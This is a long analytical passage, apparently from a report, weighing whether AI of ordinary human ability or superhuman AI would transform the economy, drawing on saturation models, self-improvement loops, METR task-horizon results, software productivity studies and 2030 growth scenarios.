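Even if better thinking kept improving decisions, people and machines would still have to carry them out. Kording and Marinescu, a neuroscientist and an economist, build a model around this limit in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Brookings Institution, 2025). They divide the economy into a physical sector, which acts on the world, and an intelligence sector, which makes those actions more effective. Surgeons, courtroom lawyers and classroom teachers belong to the physical sector because their work has to happen in person. Kording and Marinescu count a job as physical if it requires the use of feet or legs, and by that measure about 30% of American workers have physical jobs.

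Total output is

Y = [τ × P^ρ + (1 − τ) × I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

P is the output of the physical sector, and I is the output of the intelligence sector. The weight τ (tau) is 0.2 in their main example. The power ρ (rho) plays the same role as θ in Benjamin Jones's model of research. The further it is below zero, the more the scarcer input limits the result. Nobody has measured ρ directly, so they use a value of −0.67 from studies of how easily American manufacturers can replace workers with machines.

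If I grows without limit while P stays the same, I^ρ falls to zero and output approaches τ^(1/ρ) × P, or about 11 times P. Output cannot exceed that level, however much intelligence the economy has. The table applies their formula to an economy in which AI already does all intelligence work and everyone works in the physical sector with a fixed stock of equipment. The right-hand column uses the highest ρ they test in the same part of the paper.

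| Amount of AI | Output if ρ is −0.67 | Output if ρ is −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 1 | 1 |
| 2 times | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 times | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| 100 times | 2.9 | 23 |
| 1,000 times | 3.1 | 97 |
| Unlimited | 3.2 | About 2.3 million |

With ρ at −0.67, the first tenfold increase in AI more than doubles output, and all further increases together raise it by less than 50%. With ρ at −0.1, output still has a ceiling, but one so high that it hardly matters. Whether intelligence saturates soon enough to be noticeable therefore depends on ρ, whose value Kording and Marinescu had to take from elsewhere.

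The model also keeps the physical sector fixed, apart from the workers who move into it. In practice, some of the extra intelligence would go into building robots, factories and power stations, which would raise P and therefore the ceiling. Kording and Marinescu expect this to be slow. They report that American capital input grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024, while the price of a given AI task halves about every six months. Shulman expects machines to build machines much faster than that.

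The model measures AI in effective compute, so a thousand copies of an ordinary AI can count the same as a smaller number of brilliant ones. The saturation it predicts would therefore limit a large ordinary workforce just as much as a superhuman one. A superhuman mind would have an advantage only if it got more from the same equipment in ways that no number of ordinary minds would find, a possibility the formula leaves out.

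Kording and Marinescu also cite Lewis Terman's study, which followed American children with very high IQs into adulthood. Most had good but unremarkable careers, and two boys Terman had tested and rejected later won Nobel Prizes. They also cite research that found cognitive ability declines slightly among the top 3% of earners. Neither finding is strong evidence about discovery, because salaries also depend on ambition, luck and choice of industry. In mathematics, the Olympiad scores described earlier suggest that exceptional ability does matter.

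### How far brains are from physical limits

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that physics allows AI to think much faster than people. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that transistors can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Even if a computer needed a thousand consecutive switching steps to do the work of one firing neuron, it could think 10,000 times as fast as a person. They treat this as a rough lower bound on what is possible, and they expect AI to think better as well as faster.

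The calculation shows that thinking faster than a brain is physically possible, but it doesn't show what the extra thinking would achieve. The models of 2026 think perhaps four to seven times as fast as people, so the far higher speeds that hardware could in principle reach aren't yet available at a price anyone wants to pay. Most of the argument is also about speed, which an AI of ordinary ability could have too.

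Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that small advantages in science and planning can give one group power over another, as with the Spanish conquistadors. But the conquistadors' success shows how much inherited technology can matter between people of equal intelligence. They had steel, horses, ships and many local allies. They also brought diseases to which Native Americans had no immunity.

Shulman's estimate of the returns is more modest. He notes that wages can double with a university degree and double again with a graduate degree. He finds it plausible that a much better mind could be worth 4, 8 or 16 times as much as a typical worker with a graduate degree, though he wouldn't expect a million years of education to multiply wages by 10,000. These wage gaps overstate the effect of education, because people who get advanced degrees were often more able to begin with.

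In Erdil and Besiroglu's growth formula, an AI that did 16 times as much work for the same price would make growth about seven times as fast. An ordinary AI at a sixteenth of the price would have the same effect. If the cost of running a model of a given ability keeps falling tenfold a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, ordinary AI would reach that price in about 14 months. A smarter AI would have a lasting advantage only on problems that ordinary AIs can't solve, however many work on them.

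In Go, searching through many possible moves can make up for weaker judgment about each one. DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaGo Zero used a neural network to suggest moves and then searched through their consequences. Without the search, the network had a rating of about 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion. With the search, the rating was about 5,185, far above any human player. But the program knew the rules exactly and could simulate thousands of possible games, which a company choosing a new product can't do with possible markets.

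### What separates people from chimpanzees

People who expect a great deal from superhuman intelligence often compare humans with chimpanzees. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Humans number eight billion and have cities, medicine and spacecraft, while the few hundred thousand chimpanzees depend largely on human decisions for their survival. If a modest change in the brain made that much difference, another might too.

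Nearly all of the economic difference between people and chimpanzees appeared while the human brain stayed roughly the same, as people added to what earlier generations knew. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people lived in small numbers by hunting and gathering. Farming began about 12,000 years ago and modern economic growth about 250 years ago. Human brains did not get bigger before either, so brain size doesn't explain the timing well. Neanderthals also had brains as large as ours, but they died out.

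In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on tests of space, quantity and cause, but much better on tests of learning from others. That suggests social learning was an important part of what changed as human intelligence evolved. The study can't settle the question, because a two-year-old's brain is still developing and an adult would beat any chimpanzee at most of the tests.

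The anthropologist Joseph Henrich often tells the story of Robert Burke and William Wills, who became stranded in the Australian interior in 1861. They starved in a region where Aboriginal people lived well, partly because they didn't know how to safely prepare nardoo, a local plant. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha people took him in. The explorers were no less intelligent than the Yandruwandha, but they lacked the knowledge that people there had built up over many generations.

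A society can accumulate far more knowledge by getting slightly better at passing it on. Suppose each generation invents one new technique and passes on 90% of what it already knows. The society's stock of techniques will level off at ten, because it will then lose one for every one it invents. If each generation passes on 99%, the stock will level off at 100, even though people are no more inventive.

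Intelligence and culture are hard to separate. Chimpanzees can't build up a technology over generations, however many of them there are, and a change in the brain must have made that possible for people. But once people could do it, numbers, time and good copying seem to have accounted for most of the progress that followed. An AI already has much of human culture, because it learned from what people have written, so it can't gain that advantage again by getting smarter. Copying a trained model also preserves everything it has learned. The primate comparison therefore supports the case for large numbers of ordinary minds at least as well as the case for a superhuman one, unless there is another threshold above us as important as cumulative culture was, which we can't rule out.

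### Smith's three channels

Smith thinks Chollet may be right about individual intelligence, but that AI could still bring huge productivity gains. He gives three reasons, none of which requires an AI much smarter overall than a person. The first is that companies can build more AI workers whenever they are willing to invest, which is the mechanism behind the growth models discussed earlier.

The second concerns know-how that no one has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for the machines that print advanced chips. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be about a millimetre tall. Smith argues that no rival can steal the method, because it consists of countless small techniques spread among many employees, some of whom don't notice they are using them. China's lead in refining rare earths rests on the same kind of knowledge,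 built up over four decades.

Smith imagines an American refinery whose workers wear cameras and sensor gloves while instruments record the rest of the plant. AI could combine this information, suggest small changes, see which ones worked and try again. That takes patience and an enormous capacity for data rather than brilliance. It also takes workers who are willing to be recorded and a plant that can tolerate failed trials. A refinery that starts with poor methods may have few good ones to record, so it would have to discover many of them by testing changes on successive batches of chemicals.

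Smith's third channel is "cloud laws", his term for regularities that are too complicated for people to grasp or explain but that machines can use. Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules behind conversation and made little progress. Language models now converse fluently, though nobody can write down the rules they follow. Smith suggests that plasma, turbulence or parts of the social sciences might also follow cloud laws.

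This third channel is hard to classify. A machine that uses patterns no person can follow does something better than any human can, at least in one field, which is what superhuman intelligence means here. Yet AlphaFold does this for proteins and can't hold a conversation. It also depended on roughly 170,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out by experiment over half a century. Without comparable data, a machine may be unable to find a cloud law even if one exists. The gain from this channel may depend more on measurement than on how intelligent the machine is.

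### Whether human-level AI would soon make itself smarter

Many AI researchers would say that an AI workforce of ordinary human ability would be only a brief stage on the way to a superhuman one. If AI could do AI research as well as people, it would soon design a better AI, which would in turn design a better one.

The loop could run without any new chips. Better software lets the same computers do more research, and more research produces better software. Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on how much each doubling of research improves the software. Suppose AI does all the research and the company's total research effort so far has just doubled. The next doubling requires twice as much work. It will take less time than the last one if the software is now more than twice as efficient, and more time if the software is less than twice as efficient.

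The table assumes that the first doubling of total research takes a year.

| Improvement in efficiency with each doubling of research | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 7.5 years | 33 years |
| 2 times | 1 year | 10 years |
| 2.1 times | 7.7 months | 8.1 years |
| 3 times | 9.5 days | 3 years |

At Tadepalli's estimate of 2.1, the loop speeds up, but slowly enough that the economy would have years to put each new generation of AI to work. A small error in the estimate would mean that the acceleration is fast or doesn't happen at all. The returns could also fall as the easiest improvements ran out, which would slow a loop that started fast.

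In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad criticised the idea that self-improving AI would rapidly become far more intelligent than humans. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, which its supporters haven't provided. He says that good ideas get harder to find and that bottlenecks can stop the acceleration. He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvement at tasks such as chess and weather forecasting.

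His point that ideas get harder to find doesn't rule out an accelerating loop. Bloom and colleagues found that it took about 18 times as many researchers to keep chips improving at their usual pace in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore doubled about four times, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled more than 20 times, so each doubling of research still brought roughly five doublings of transistors. Increasingly expensive factories also contributed to those gains, so the same ratio may not hold for software.

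The point about chess depends on the scale used to measure skill. Under the Elo rating system, a 400-point advantage means an expected score of ten points to the opponent's one, and an 800-point advantage means a hundred to one. As the rating advantage grows steadily, that ratio grows exponentially. For weather forecasts, each extra day of warning is only a linear gain. Thorstad is right that we don't know which of these general intelligence resembles, and anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion needs to show that it doesn't resemble weather forecasting.

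His point about bottlenecks is the most serious, because AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. Suppose a company's chips can complete a full training run in 100 days. If it uses all its chips to test new ideas at 1% of that scale, it can run one test a day. A million AI researchers instead of a thousand would give it more ideas to choose from, but it could still run only one test a day. Better software relaxes this limit somewhat, since more efficient methods let the company train an equally capable model with less compute. But some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, so researchers can't keep shrinking the tests. As with slow laboratory experiments, better judgement about what to test would help more than additional researchers.

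The experience of AI companies in 2026 fits a limit of this kind. Even with AI writing most of its code, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress. This finding doesn't rule out a smaller acceleration or show what would happen if AI took over the remaining work.

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the same slow economic change even if AI did improve itself, because they think the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the software. An AI can't shorten a drug trial or reform air traffic control by rewriting its own code. Their argument is persuasive about how fast hospitals and airports would change, but less persuasive about whether superhuman AI would ever exist, since a company could build it in its own data centres long before anyone else had worked out how to use it.

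Copies of a typical adult could not start a loop in which AI builds better AI, but copies of a typical AI researcher might, if most progress comes from patiently testing many small improvements. If it comes from a few people with unusually good ideas about what to try, the AI would have to match those people before it could build a better successor.

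## Why systems that beat experts on tests have not yet transformed the economy

By late 2026, AI had produced proofs for open problems in mathematics, roughly matched the best human forecasters and raised more money for charity than professional canvassers. Yet most people still had much the same jobs as before. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes the effects on the labour market so far as relatively muted, even though AI use has grown rapidly.

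So high test scores are not enough to transform an economy. This counts against the view that the change would begin once AI could outthink an expert, but it doesn't support the view that we must wait for a superhuman mind. AI is already better at mathematics than nearly everyone, and what it lacks doesn't seem to be more brilliance.

The argument that average human ability would be enough still stands, because it concerns AI that can do each job about as well as the people who now do it. A system that could prove a theorem but couldn't keep a small firm's accounts for a month would not meet that standard. But people could use this reply to explain away any disappointing result, so it is convincing only if they can name and measure what the systems lack.

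### Long tasks and high reliability

METR gives AI models tasks that people have also done, then fits a curve to how each model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, was at least 16 hours of human working time. Its 80% horizon is four hours, according to the technology writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

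On METR's curve, the odds of success rise by the same factor each time the task gets half as long. It takes two halvings to get from 16 hours to four, and the odds rise from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1, so each halving doubles them. If we treat 16 hours as exact, then

odds of success = 16 ÷ length of the task in hours

| Success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 90% | 1 hour 47 minutes |
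| 99% | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1 minute |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and tests of this kind can't measure such high success rates well because a few faulty tasks would distort the result. Still, the table shows why a model that seems brilliant to a tester can seem unreliable to an employer. An office that needed 99% reliability could let this model work unsupervised for only about ten minutes.

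This limit may be temporary. The 99% horizon has to double between six and seven times to reach 16 hours. If the whole curve keeps shifting towards longer tasks, with the horizon doubling every four months, that would take a little over two years.

In November 2026, METR published newer results from tests that include much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

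METR also added tasks that depend on judgement, on which the models did much worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI companies can train a model intensively on work that a computer can mark, such as programming and mathematics, but this is harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm.

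### The same models at work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents succeed at tasks from the company's own research. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore succeed about half the time on OpenAI tasks that would take a person a few hours, while in METR's tests they do so on tasks that would take about a week.

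The gap is even wider at higher reliability. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for faulty tools and for researchers' ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 41 times the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI figure.

Part of the gap between test results and economic impact comes from how testers measure the time people need for a task. METR measures how long generally skilled programmers take, and an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times as fast. The rest is probably because real work is messier than a test, with unclear goals and no automatic marking.

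Naam thinks the gap is growing, because the agents' success rate at OpenAI improved more slowly than the forecasts implied. But OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports OpenAI's warning that they may have changed the mix of tasks as the agents improved. If they began delegating harder work, the success rate would understate the agents' progress.

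The results also vary greatly between kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 72% of technical questions. They succeeded at only 29% of tasks that involved building environments for training and testing models, and 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Researchers still credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra.

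The agents are still very useful. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's staff. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October. These researchers work alongside the agents and can catch their mistakes, which is different from leaving the agents to do the job alone.

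### Infante's translation firm

The software engineer Andre Infante explains the difference between impressive and useful AI in terms of ceilings and floors. A model's ceiling is the hardest task it can sometimes do, and its floor is the easiest task it sometimes fails. In people, the two are usually fairly close. A manager who sees an accountant handle the accounts for a difficult merger can assume that the accountant can also add up a column of figures, but can't assume the same about an AI.

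He argues that once a model is good enough to do a task at all, improving its worst work matters far more than improving its best. His example is a firm that translates non-fiction books. A person takes 300 hours to translate a book of 5,000 sentences, which costs $18,000 at $60 an hour. A machine translation costs almost nothing to produce, but checking it takes 100 hours, or $6,000, even if it turns out to be perfect. Each wrong sentence that reaches readers costs the firm $50 in lost business, a figure he admits is arbitrary.

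Suppose redoing a wrong sentence costs as much as translating it from scratch, which is $3.60. If the machine gets a fraction e of the sentences wrong, the firm's costs are

check and correct: $6,000 + $18,000 × e

publish unchecked: $250,000 × e

| Sentences the machine gets right | Check and correct | Publish unchecked | Human hours with the cheapest method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $19,500 | $187,500 | 300 (people translate everything) |
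| 50% | $15,000 | $125,000 | 250 |
| 90% | $7,800 | $25,000 | 130 |
| 97% | $6,540 | $7,500 | 109 |
| 98% | $6,360 | $5,000 | 0 |

A translation machine that is 25% accurate leaves a firm worse off than having no machine. Between 50% and 97%, it saves the firm more money as its accuracy rises, but people still have to read every page. At 98%, they no longer have to do any of the work. If the machine could also translate difficult poetry, it would not save this firm any more money.

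If each error cost $5,000 instead of $50, as it might in instructions for a medicine, the firm would keep checking until the machine made only about one mistake per book. The final jump therefore comes much later in some jobs than in others. In practice, the jump would also be less sudden, because sentences vary in difficulty and human translators make mistakes too.

Infante's model may also explain why AI hasn't caused mass unemployment. More authors may pay for translation if it gets cheaper, so the firm may need as many translators as before, as long as people still check the work. Similarly, compilers, which turn readable programs into machine instructions, made each programmer far more productive, and the number of programmers grew enormously.

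He sees the same pattern in self-driving cars. Waymo, Google's sister company, could complete demonstration routes in 2010 but took about 15 years to become reliable enough to run a taxi business without a safety driver. A reader of his essay points out that people still watch such cars remotely. At Cruise, a rival company, each person monitored 15 to 20 cars in 2023.

This supports the argument that average human ability would be enough. A typical translator isn't brilliant, but she rarely turns a sentence into nonsense without noticing, and the firm in the example would gain most from a machine with the same reliability.

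### Twice as many changes to check

Software companies adopted AI early and keep detailed records, so they offer the best evidence on how its work fits into a business. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a medium-sized company whose chief technology officer set a target of doubling engineers' output within a year, starting in June 2025. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

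The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI made developers 1.46 times as productive by this measure.

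The typical change nearly doubled in size, so developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. The company accepted 85% of pull requests, down from 91%, and the share it later reversed didn't rise.

But the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold while total pull requests roughly tripled, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The company made up for the shortage of human reviewers by using AI, which reviewed 84% of changes by the end, but nobody yet knows how many faults will appear years later as a result. The researchers point out that their data don't measure how much the extra code was worth.

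People seem to skip checks where mistakes would do the least harm. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) examines software projects that accept some changes without review. When an AI agent wrote the change, these projects skipped review for 69% of changes to tests but only 25% of bug fixes. Ordinary workers earn trust in much the same way, and AI might earn more as its record grows.

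### From code to software that people use

A company can accept twice as many code changes without making a better product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because by 2026 many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately.

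The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from automatic completion of lines to agents that work alone.

| What developers produced | Output with AI compared with output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Released versions | 1.3 times |

A 180% rise in coding activity led to a 30% rise in releases. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, which implies stronger bottlenecks than in Benjamin Jones's main example.

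They also examined four places where people download software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find the good ones. Some of the benefit could also be in software that companies write for their own use, which these figures don't include.

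AI companies show a similar gap between what individuals feel and what the organisation achieves. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal polls, Anthropic's staff thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, and warned that its own estimate relies on easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

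METR attributes about 80% of that acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. It is confident that faster growth in compute wasn't the cause. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano partly disagree, because they find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's report.

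### Learning the job

A new employee gradually learns how the firm works by making mistakes and asking colleagues. After a year, she knows which customer always pays late and why nobody changes one piece of old software. An AI without retraining or good notes starts its thousandth task with no more information about the firm than it had for its first.

The evidence that missing insider knowledge holds AI back is indirect. If an expert in a field can be up to ten times as fast as a skilled outsider, this missing knowledge could account for much of the gap between AI's performance in METR's tests and in OpenAI's offices. One study found that adopting AI raised output by 44% in code collections created since 2022, but only about 12% in older ones, and the 12% estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Old code often depends on things that only long-serving staff remember. But the newer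 collections also used more modern programming languages, so the code's age may not explain the difference.

At that company, much of the improvement may have come from developers learning what to delegate to AI and how to explain it. Their output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept rising as they used it more, roughly doubling after nine months. But the models also improved over those months, and He and colleagues couldn't separate the two effects.

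An AI system that knows more physics than its manager may still be unable to learn a firm's habits, which almost any employee can do. If this is the main thing such systems lack, it is an unusually clear example of a gap in ordinary ability.

### Jobs that need a body

AI that works only through a computer can't replace a plumber. Korinek and colleagues use records of how people use Anthropic's Claude to estimate the share of each occupation's working time that goes on tasks with substantial Claude use. They count a task at half weight when AI only assists. The average share is 22% in management, professional, sales and office jobs, and 1% in all others. Claude is only one of several AI systems, so these figures only approximate overall AI use, but the difference between the two groups is large.

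AI's limits at physical work can't be the main reason it hasn't yet transformed the economy. Office and professional jobs employ about 62% of American workers. If AI could already do those jobs as well as the people in them, and firms were using it, the effect would be clear in economic statistics even if builders and lorry drivers worked exactly as before.

### Slow adoption and institutional friction

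Most firms don't yet use AI. Korinek and colleagues cite a US Census Bureau survey in which 18% of firms used it in late 2025. Because large firms were more likely to use AI, the firms using it employed 32% of workers. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. Even firms that count as users may apply AI to only a few tasks. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, only about four in ten respondents said that AI had affected their company's profit, and most of those put the effect below 5%.

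Slow adoption is normal for new technology. American factories had access to electric power in the 1880s, but the economic historian Paul David found that electric motors provided less than 5% of their mechanical power in 1899, a share that reached about half around 1920. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings before electricity brought its full benefit.

Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about biotechnology and its regulation, blames governance and other institutional barriers for the small economic effect of these systems. An AI might design a hospital in an afternoon, but the owner would still need planning permission and the staff would still need licences. In *Heretical Thoughts on AI*, Eli Dourado similarly suggested that the obstacles to higher productivity in some of the largest industries are legal and social rather than technical. Online video changed how people spend their evenings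 but contributed little to economic growth.

If Teslo is right, a genius would have to wait for the same permits as an ordinary worker. Friction would then give no reason to expect more from superhuman intelligence than from average human ability, unless superhuman intelligence were also better at persuading governments to change the rules. But friction can't explain everything, because programmers rarely need a licence or permit to release an app, and most of the gain in coding still disappeared before release.

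Adoption may also be slow partly because AI lacks some of an ordinary employee's abilities. A firm doesn't have to redesign its business to hire another bookkeeper, because she can learn its existing systems and ask when something is unclear. An AI that could do the same would be much easier to adopt than electricity was. Firms might still hesitate over privacy or legal responsibility, but they would have fewer reasons to wait for new software and procedures.

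### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues try to show how AI's ability and adoption combine. They describe three possible futures for the American economy, without saying how likely each is. The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the company that makes Claude, published their paper in September 2026.

| | Mid-2026 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
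| Share of all tasks that AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for those tasks | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker's effort | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Economic growth in 2030 | – | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Output in 2030 compared with no AI | – | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
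| Unemployment in 2030 | – | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, the model's economy would grow by 2% a year. The first two rows show a simple explanation for the lack of change so far. If AI can affect 14% of tasks and people use it for a tenth of them, it does or assists with only 1.4% of the economy's work. Even a 57% gain on that share would raise output by less than 1%, which is easy to miss among the economy's ordinary ups and downs.

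The effect on productivity depends mainly on the product of the first three rows. The model measures the gain per task on a logarithmic scale, where the three values for 2030 are 0.30, 0.45 and 0.80. Between the modest and extreme scenarios, the range of tasks rises 2.5-fold, the rate of use threefold and the gain per task about 2.7-fold. Together these increases make the effect 20 times as large, and no single one accounts for most of the difference.

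If AI became as capable as in the extreme scenario but people used it only as often as in the modest one, the effect would be a third as large as in the full extreme scenario. The effect would be even smaller, and below that of the substantial scenario, if people used AI as often as in the extreme scenario but it was only as capable as in the modest one.

None of the scenarios requires superhuman thinking. In the extreme one, AI does or helps with nearly half of today's office and professional work and more than doubles productivity where people use it. Very reliable AI of ordinary ability might be enough. But growth of 15.4% is only about half of what Davidson calls explosive, and it depends on how quickly the economy can add computers and other capital. When Korinek and colleagues vary that assumption, output in the extreme scenario is between 21% and 43% higher than without AI.

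The model leaves out advances in robotics and some of the ways automated research could lead to further automation. It can't produce an economic explosion, so it can't rule one out. It also stops in 2030, largely because robots might matter much more after that.

Almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so statistics from 2026 would look much the same whether AI were about to level off or transform the economy. AI's success rate on real work, the share of tasks for which firms use it, and the amount of human checking should differ earlier, because they can change a great deal before total output does.
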